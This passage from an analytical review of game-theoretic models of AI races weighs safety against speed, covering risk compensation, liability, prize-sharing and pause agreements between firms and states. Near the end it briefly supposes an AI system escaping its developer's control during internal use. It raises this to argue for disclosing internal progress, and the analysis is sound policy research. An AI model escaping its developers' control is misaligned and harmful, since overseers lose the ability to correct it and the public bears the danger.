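Imitation favors safety only at a higher level of risk. Consider a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and practically nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, v times as fast but only with probability 1 − p. The safe strategy comes out ahead when

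p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and developers earn more from it on average. Above 78%, safe development spreads on its own. Between the two, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would do better if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues see a need to regulate such a short race only in this range. With five developers in each race, the upper boundary rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

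*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found less unsafe development in a network where a few developers had many connections and most had few than in a uniform population. Results on a regular grid, where every developer had the same number of neighbors, were nearly the same as in the uniform population.

The 33% boundary is based only on developers' payoffs. A public that bears some of the harm without sharing the prize would want safety at lower levels of risk. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also hurts the safe developer, and neither boundary moved in a short race. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose from the setback. That is reasonable for a commercial failure, but in the worked example a catastrophe lowers the loser's payoff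 from −4 to −90.

The probability p restrains developers for a reason that has little to do with who suffers. A developer can avoid p by being careful, whereas no amount of care removes the danger represented by a in the extended version of the Armstrong model. That model can include avoidable danger too. Let p be the chance that an AI built with no precautions causes a disaster, and let precautions reduce that chance to p(1 − s). The same derivation then gives

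s = μ/(en) − (1 − p)/p

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Safety now rises with p. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1:

| Danger of a careless project (p) | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 40% | 0 | 40% |

Two people who both call alignment "hard" may therefore expect different behavior from racers. One may mean that careless work is very likely to fail while careful work succeeds, which gives a developer a reason to take care. The other may mean that even careful work will probably fail, which doesn't give a developer that reason.

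### When safer technology leads to more risk

The table also shows that total risk can rise when careless development becomes less dangerous. As p falls from 100% to 67%, the teams cut their precautions so much that the race becomes riskier overall. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model that focuses on this effect.

In this model, two states choose repeatedly as their knowledge grows, whereas each team in the Armstrong model chooses only once. Knowledge has three levels, and a state at the highest level can deploy the technology without risk. At lower levels, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the middle level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. Enmity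 has the same meaning as before.

Stafford and colleagues calculate the lowest overall risk that any equilibrium allows. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at the middle level of knowledge, and its rival is one level behind. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17% each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it immediately. Between 17% and 20%, the rival prefers to wait. Above 20%, both wait, and if the rival catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. A safety advance that cut the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version immediately.

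Two states tied at the middle level show how large the effect can be. Under the paper's assumptions, the weaker version carries a 5% risk per attempt. When the powerful version carries a 22% risk per attempt, both states choose the weaker one, and the calculated total risk is about 9%, counting repeated attempts. If research cuts the powerful version's risk to 20%, both states switch to it and the total risk rises to about 21%. Further research then lowers the total, but it doesn't return to 9% until the powerful version's risk per attempt falls to about 8%.

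Partial progress on safety is most likely to backfire when states are still holding back from deploying the most powerful version of a technology. If enmity is so high that they would deploy it anyway, any improvement in its safety is a gain. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share an advance until it makes a large difference, or work on making a weaker technology safer so that states will choose it instead. This reasoning is about weapons and other technologies that states can decline to deploy. A technique that makes careful work easier without making careless work safer has a different effect. In the Armstrong model, it lowers k, and teams respond by choosing more safety.

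In the same model, narrowing the gap between the leader and the laggard can raise or lower the risk. A laggard with little chance of winning waits, so catching up raises the risk. But when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, it gambles on deploying early. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a laboratory race were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

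### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider how knowledge of capabilities affects safety. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams choose more safety than weak ones, because a weak team seldom wins and so seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. The leader can increase safety until the runner-up would rather take the risks needed to overtake it than lose. It can therefore be more careful when its lead is larger or enmity is lower.

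Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.14 | 0% | 42% | 13% |

The risk in every row is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true knowledge causes harm. Whether teams are safer knowing only their own capabilities (private knowledge) or everyone's (public knowledge) depends on the race. Public knowledge is much safer at the enmity of the worked example. But if enmity is 1 and μ is 2, the risk is 33% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. When capability matters more, public knowledge is dangerous more often, because it is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, and that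 is more common than both teams being weak, the only case in which private knowledge is dangerous.

The highest score always wins in these calculations. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by adding luck. A parameter, m, sets how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.1 points ahead wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

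More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because developers gain more from cutting corners when luck matters less. Decisiveness also affects the value of openness. When rivals learn about each other, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they find they are nearly level. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect research to be less decisive in its early stages, when nobody knows which approach will work. On that view, openness is most useful early and becomes riskier as the goal gets close.

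They illustrate this with Cold War cases. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile program in the late 1950s, and the United States quickly built up its own forces because it believed it was far behind. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, openly showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States accelerated a satellite program it had treated as a low priority. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and the number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how much safety it gave up.

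Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state's own precautions protect it less, so it takes fewer. Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, luck plays no part, enmity is 1 and both projects contribute equally to the danger. Each state then chooses half as much safety as before, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75% when μ = 1.

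They also find that in all three information conditions, expected safety rises or stays the same as the average harm from a disaster increases. They suggest that democracies may consider a disaster more harmful than autocracies do. But a democracy would choose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it would be responding to a less cautious rival.

### Firms with limited budgets

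The number of competitors is given in these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how that number affects the race. In its model, each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

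In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI as long as the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Racers in a prisoner's dilemma face the same choice. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that market structure can push firms into such a dilemma, because competition itself makes what they build more dangerous.

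More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed, but they make it more dangerous in a crowded market. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are only a few developers, and Dziuda suggests that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

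A firm can also get its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to go more slowly and spend more on safety, and all of them may end up better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect if rivals believed its commitment.

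## Does a catastrophe that everyone shares deter anyone?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take more care when a catastrophe would be worse. Tan, a finance scholar, finds no such restraint late in a race, when a developer has an AI it could deploy and fears that its rival will deploy first. In a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, he argues that if a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, its size doesn't affect either side's decision whether to deploy.

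### How the catastrophe drops out

Two states compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of an aligned AGI.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy it.
- π is the probability that it is aligned, or 1 − q.
- S is the follower's share of V, which is zero if the winner takes all.
- D is the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each side, written here as a positive number.

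The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when they are set equal. What remains is the deployment threshold, the value of V above which a state will deploy to avoid coming second:

V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

A state with no rival would ask instead whether deployment was worth more than nothing. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives the break-even threshold, which does include D:

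V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

With π = 0.7, S = 0 and I = 10, the thresholds are:

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Deployment threshold | Break-even threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14.3 | 52.9 | 38.6 |
| 900 | 14.3 | 400 | 385.7 |

Tan calls the gap the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Suppose V is 30 and D is 90. The expected payoff is −16 for deploying and −27 for letting the rival deploy. If D is 900, the payoffs are −259 and −270, so deploying is still better by 11.

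The gap here is the break-even threshold minus the deployment threshold, and it grows with D. Proposition 3 in the paper subtracts them in the opposite order but still has the gap increasing, which is a sign error.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because the leader gets V only if the AI is aligned. If π fell from 0.7 to 0.35, the deployment threshold would double to 28.6. That would do little to restrain the leader if V were hundreds of times larger than I, as it might be for a technology that could transform the world economy.

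### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Fear of a shared disaster is thought to have kept the peace between nuclear powers, so Tan applies the same method to a nuclear first strike. Now π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. Waiting preserves the peace, which has a payoff of zero, so a state strikes only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

This is the break-even threshold with S = 0, so it rises from 52.9 to 400 as D rises from 90 to 900. It also rises as a first strike becomes less likely to succeed. If π were 0.1 and D were 90, it would be 910.

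In the AI race, by contrast, the follower suffers the catastrophe even though it deployed nothing. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that mutually assured destruction is then "merely a baseline condition" and deters nobody.

But the nuclear calculation also assumes that the enemy won't strike if the state waits, whereas the AI calculation assumes that the rival will deploy. If a nuclear power were certain that its enemy was about to launch, waiting would not save it, and D would cancel out of the nuclear calculation too. D would return to the AI calculation if the developer could count on its rival to wait. Tan explains the difference by arguing that a nuclear attacker fears retaliation, while nobody can retaliate against a state with an aligned AGI. But a state that deploys still has to fear its own AI, and below the break-even threshold, that is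 reason enough not to deploy if the rival is waiting.

A leader also risks preventive war, one of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that such an attack would necessarily work, or that a state would lightly go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might lead a state to take a similar risk. The threat of attack could deter a leader because much of the damage would fall on the leader's own project and so, unlike a shared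 loss, would not cancel out, but it would also increase the danger of war.

### Two ways to change the payoffs

Tan's first remedy is private liability, a penalty that only the leader pays. A developer would put money in escrow or issue a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would forfeit the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty can't depend on the catastrophe, since there might be nobody left to collect it. If the penalty for misalignment is K, the deployment threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)K)/((1 − 2S)π).

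He sets K at 2D because each side would lose D in a catastrophe, and a planner concerned with both would count both losses. In the example with D = 90, a penalty of 180 raises the deployment threshold from 14.3 to 91.4, where deployment breaks even for the two sides together. The leader's own break-even threshold also rises, to 130, because the leader has to allow for the penalty as well as the catastrophe. Liability can therefore prevent deployments that are bad for the two sides together, but it doesn't stop a leader from deploying at an expected loss to itself.

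Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks full liability is more practical for accidents that people would survive. A smaller penalty would still help, since a penalty of 30 would raise the threshold to 27.1. But someone has to collect the money, and no authority has power over both the United States and China.

His second remedy is to share the prize through a windfall clause, the device that Bova and colleagues studied as a way to reduce enmity. A larger S raises the deployment threshold, and an equal split removes any incentive to go first. The share needed to close the suicide region is:

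S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, the follower would have to receive 42% of the prize if D is 90 and 49% if D is 900. A 20% share would raise the deployment threshold only from 14.3 to 23.8. The follower would also have to believe that the winner would hand over the share, which is hardest to believe in the case Tan worries about most, where the winner is too powerful for anyone to force it to.

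Tan also considers verification. If monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could safely wait until deployment passed its break-even threshold. But near the end of the race, a laggard that learned from the same monitoring that it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system at once. He therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

### Why the one-shot games give the opposite answer

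Abraham and colleagues at RAND also model a disaster that both countries share, but in their one-shot game the countries choose before the race begins, and restraint is stable if the disaster is bad enough. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, so deterrence comes too late and holding back would not prevent the disaster.

The worked example contains both results. The table shows what an actor gains by racing instead of holding back when q is 30% (π = 0.7).

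| Value of catastrophe | If the rival races | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | +4.9 | −20 |
| −900 | +4.9 | −263 |

If the rival races, the actor faces the same 30% risk whatever it does, so making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't affect its choice. If the rival holds back, the actor can avoid the catastrophe by holding back too, and a worse catastrophe gives it a much stronger reason to do so. In RAND's payoffs, too, the shared harm cancels out when the other country accelerates, but not when it keeps to the baseline pace.

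If both states can wait, the suicide region between the two thresholds is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to deploy if it expects its rival to deploy and to wait if it expects its rival to wait. A larger D widens the range of values in which states may deploy at an expected loss, but it equally widens the range in which neither would break a mutual pause it trusted. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, and that a warning shot would change little by itself, because neither alters the payoffs. His algebra doesn't establish the claim about pauses, because it includes no value for the case in which nobody deploys.

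### How certain must the rival's deployment be?

Tan's formula can be extended to a state that isn't sure what its rival will do. Suppose that if the state waits, there is a probability r that nobody deploys, which is worth zero. Otherwise the rival deploys. In a winner-takes-all race, the deployment threshold becomes:

V = (I + r(1 − π)D)/π

| Chance that nobody deploys if the state waits (r) | Threshold if D = 90 | Threshold if D = 900 |
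|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 18.1 | 52.9 |
| 50% | 33.6 | 207.1 |
| 100% | 52.9 | 400 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only when r, the chance that waiting works, is zero. If D is 900, a 10% chance restrains a state as much as certainty would if D were 90. People who expect extinction should therefore care about even a small chance of stopping the race. Tan's conclusion is still nearly right if r is tiny, or if D is modest and r is low.

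A state can also reduce the danger without stopping its rival. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still finish first, and if it does, its AI is safe. In a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, a leader might have an 80% chance of winning when both states go at the same pace. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls to about 47%, but the risk of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to about 8%. By their formula, the leader prefers to pause if a catastrophe is at least about three times as bad as a safe win is good. For evenly matched states, the threshold is about nine times. States in Tan's model can't reduce the danger this way, because when one waits, its rival is ready to deploy immediately.

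*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leader with a rival six months behind. The rival gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If both race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29% if the leader moves its research effort into safety, but only to 71% if it moves all its computing power to serving customers.

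Those figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's project is also completed, the same pause with safety research reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, and Tan's claim that one side's restraint prevents almost nothing is nearly correct. The numbers come from an illustrative scenario rather than measurements of real programs, but they show how much the benefit of a pause depends on what happens after the first country finishes.

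### Is the danger the same whoever deploys?

The cancellation also requires both projects to be equally dangerous. If the state's own AI has a probability π of being aligned and its rival's has a probability π′, then in a winner-takes-all race the state deploys when:

V > (I + (π′ − π)D)/π

Suppose a state's own figure is 70% and its rival's is 80%. The threshold rises from 27.1 to 142.9 as D rises from 90 to 900, so a worse catastrophe now deters a state that trusts its own work less than its rival's. A state that thinks its rival is the more dangerous one has a reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Even a small difference can matter, because if D is 900, each percentage point counts for 9, almost as much as the entire cost of deployment.

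The same formula applies when the rival is equally careful but not yet ready. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, and raising π from 70% to 80% takes about a third more time. A state that expects its rival to deploy only after that extra work has a reason to wait, even if it is sure the rival will deploy eventually. D cancels only if the rival would deploy an equally unsafe system.

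Two active projects may also be more dangerous than one. Gan allows for this in a game about agreements, where a country that discovers its rival advancing in secret can either restart its own program or keep waiting. Restarting is worthwhile when the illustrative risks are mild. But if a race carries the simulation's 80% risk from the outset, the leader would rather keep waiting, even though its rival is already advancing. Restarting would add to the shared danger, so the danger does not cancel out when the leader compares its options.

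### Does the winner take everything?

Doubts about the prize weaken Tan's conclusion in a different way. A follower that keeps 30% of the value (S = 0.3) has less reason to rush, and the deployment threshold rises from 14.3 to 35.7. But as long as S is below one half, the threshold does not depend on D, so it is the same for a survivable accident as for extinction.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

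As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted, control is most likely to fail during a sudden leap, so a low S would probably come with a low π. A state would then be least likely to enjoy the prize when it had the strongest reason to go first.

### What evidence would tell the cases apart?

Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of existential risk, and that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. These events fit his model, but they can't show whether rivals would stop together, because they would also fit a prisoner's dilemma between governments that thought the risk was low, or an assurance game between governments that didn't trust each other.

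The most direct evidence would be a rival's response to restraint. One side could verifiably delay a training run or limit a computing cluster while giving up only a small part of its lead. If the rival repeatedly did the same, r would be well above zero. If it used each delay to catch up, Tan's assumption would look sound, at least for restraint on that scale.

Some evidence suggests that China's behavior depends on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. They warn that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep describing the situation as a race. However, Roussel and colleagues report that critics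 of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan doesn't show how its government would respond to a verified pause, and public restraint could hide a secret program.

Technical evidence matters too. If followers depend heavily on copying a leader's advances and normally need many months to do it, the leader can pause for a while without losing its lead. Comparable safety tests on both sides' systems would show whether the danger is the same whoever deploys. It would also help to know whether an aligned AI could protect people from a misaligned one built later. If it could not, a leader's caution would achieve little unless the follower was also cautious.

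## Can rivals slow down together without an enforcer?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. Two months later, the two economists published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which analyzes when profit-seeking firms that can watch each other and change speed would slow down without a government to make them.

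### A race against a moving safety threshold

In the second paper's model, two firms at every moment each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

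There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which stays level or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. During a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress makes both firms richer. The only harm from a disaster is that both firms' profits end permanently. In the worked example, a firm that counted only its own lost profits would value catastrophe at 0 instead of −90, and would build unless catastrophe were certain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have more reason to be careful because they already earn profits that they could lose.

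Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, a firm always goes at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance alongside it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down to let it, unless continuing to race would be more profitable.

Whether a strategy can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give an endless race starting from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise.

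| Effective hazard | If α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From there up to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

These are rates rather than probabilities, so a constant hazard of 0.9 means about a 59% chance of disaster in one unit of time. A racing firm takes one unit of time to gain one unit of capability.

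The cutoffs come from the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing. Pacing reduces its capability growth by 1 − g, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains (1 − g)β. Joint pacing is therefore worthwhile once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), but if the rival never slows down, the hazard must exceed (1 − g)α.

Even then, slowing down alone helps a firm only if it is ahead, since the leader's capability determines the danger. If the two firms are level and one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger stays the same, so one firm's restraint protects nobody, as in Tan's model.

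Threats don't make restraint possible at lower levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a "grim trigger", in which both firms pace until one speeds up, after which both race forever. It sustains pacing only above the same lower cutoff, because a firm can always secure the value of a joint race by racing. Firms also don't necessarily use cooperation for safety. For some parameter values, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

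### Why a leader may refuse to go first

At an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.4 times their current profit by slowing down together and 0.345 times by racing, but they may still race.

Suppose one firm is at the threshold and its rival, which always races, is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and then both race. The leader gets a short period without danger but loses its lead. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it races.

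The same formulas give the value of the slowdown at other levels of danger, and when the rival paces after catching up:

| Effective hazard | Race from the start | Slow down, then both race | Slow down, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At 0.9, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. The leader races at 0.4 and slows down at 1.2, whatever it expects. The middle range is therefore much like an assurance game.

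A firm's binding promise to be cautious does not always lead its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a credible commitment to go slowly can have that effect. In the model here, however, if a firm promised to pace no matter what and the hazard were a constant 0.9, a rival level with it would earn 0.417 by racing ahead and only 0.4 by pacing. Pacing is stable in this range because a firm that falls behind will race to catch up, so each firm's restraint has to be conditional on its rival's.

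A large lead also makes restraint harder. At 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 units ahead would do better to race forever than to slow down immediately, even if its rival were sure to pace after catching up. The leader would have to wait too long and give up too much.

*IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain between unequal rivals in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement, so the bargain can hold without an outside enforcer. But Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

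### Faster safety, patience and lost ground

Faster progress on safety makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier doesn't get as far ahead of the threshold. But it also makes racing less rewarding compared with pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold can move faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, assuming that the hazard rises no faster than in proportion to the frontier's distance beyond the threshold.

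Their 0.9 case uses a hazard that rises in a straight line. Keeping that line and changing only the speed of safety gives:

| Speed of safety (g) | Effective hazard | Cutoffs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 0.8 and 1.6 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Only pacing |

As g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the effective hazard halves, but the upper cutoff falls even further. Stafford and colleagues found that a safety advance could tempt states to deploy a dangerous technology sooner. Their advance makes the risky option safer, whereas a faster-moving threshold also lets a careful firm advance more quickly. Safety research still doesn't guarantee restraint in this model, because racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises linearly and is low enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

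Patience helps only if the hazard grows as the frontier pulls ahead, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. In the 0.9 case, halving the rate at which firms discount future profits, from 3 to 1.5, raises the effective hazard to about 1.26, and racing stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard is the same at every distance, patience doesn't change which strategies are equilibria.

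Pessimism about how far safety already lags can have the opposite effect from pessimism about the hazard. Two level firms that are already above the threshold and face a constant hazard of 0.9 will pause if the threshold can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they gain more by racing, because a pause would leave them exposed to the hazard while their profits stopped growing.

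*Racing to Ruin* describes a related effect, "nothing left to lose", in which a firm in greater danger has less reason to stop when the danger never goes away. Suppose a firm discounts the future at 5% a year and already faces a 5% yearly hazard. A step that adds one percentage point to the hazard reduces the value of its future profits by about 9%. If the existing hazard is 45%, the same step reduces that value by only about 2%.

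### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm can always see the other's capability. But AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, and a rival learns of the model only when it is deployed. A firm that cheats can therefore race for the length of the lag before its rival responds.

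By then it has a lead that its rival cannot close, because both will race at the same speed from that point on. The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on how dangerous it is to race. For a hazard that is constant above the threshold, and the same α, β, g and discount rate as before, their formula gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
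| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a danger level of 0.9, a lag of 0.61 lets a cheater build a lead of about 0.3 units, just enough to offset its loss from the race that follows. At 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by racing even if its rival never reacts, so a firm that could race in secret still has no reason to cheat if it expects its rival to pace. But both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and danger level, because neither can make the race safer by slowing down alone.

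Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who follow a company's research from the inside, such as those from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They probably understate the case for disclosure, because they model an AI system as harmless until its release. A system that escaped its developer's control during internal use would be dangerous before any rival knew it existed.

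The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during a pause. Gan studies an agreement between two countries whose stock of computing power doubles every six months during the pause. The follower needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheats at the start, but only 5.7 months if it waits until month 24. As this window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative example, the cost of this monitoring exceeds the benefit of cooperating once the window falls below 6.9 months, in month 19.

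If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. Verified safety research on both sides, which makes cooperation more valuable, would extend the original agreement to between months 25 and 26. Gan compares these dates with Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development for five years. In this example, neither cheaper monitoring nor verified safety research would be enough by itself to sustain a pause that long. Rivals that are more alike have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

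### When AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. In each round, two countries choose between the baseline pace and acceleration, and there is a fixed chance h that one of them develops AGI and ends the game. Otherwise, each earns an interim return from its progress so far, and the next round begins.

The uncertain ending can sustain restraint, because a country that accelerates now risks losing future cooperation. If both countries knew which round was the last, and accelerating was the dominant choice in a single round, both would accelerate in the last round whatever had happened before. Restraint in the round before it would then earn no reward, so they would accelerate there too, and so on back to the first round.

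Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. As in the one-shot version, A and B are the payoffs for finishing first and second, x is the chance that the slower country still wins, and c is the shared cost of acceleration. Let C be the interim return when both countries keep to the baseline and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

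[h/(1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The second bracket is the gain from accelerating alone in the one-shot game. It gets less weight when h is smaller, because it matters only when AGI arrives. With the worked example's values and x = 0.3, accelerating alone improves a country's prospects by 2.8 before subtracting c. For an added risk of one percentage point, c is about 1, which leaves a gain of 1.8. To deter a country from accelerating alone, the baseline's payoff per round must exceed the payoff from accelerating alone by at least 1.8 if h is 50%, but by only 0.1 if h is 5%.

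However, F may well exceed C, because faster development could bring better products to market sooner. Interim returns would then give countries another reason to race.

Countries that can respond to each other need much less danger to hold back. Abraham and colleagues consider a grim trigger here too, with permanent acceleration as the punishment. If interim returns are the same at every pace, restraint holds when

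c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A cheater gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival can react, which takes one round. In the worked example, with a perfectly safe baseline, the added risk needed to deter cheating is:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Added risk needed |
|---|---|
| One-shot game | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 0.15 points |

This result is sensitive to what countries earn before AGI arrives. If acceleration paid a country 0.05 more per round, whatever its rival did, the last figure would rise from 0.15 to about 1.2 points, because a small benefit adds up when AGI is many rounds away. Abraham and colleagues find that a distant AGI favors cooperation if countries earn more per round when both keep to the baseline than when both accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh assume nearly the opposite, that equal progress raises both firms' profits.

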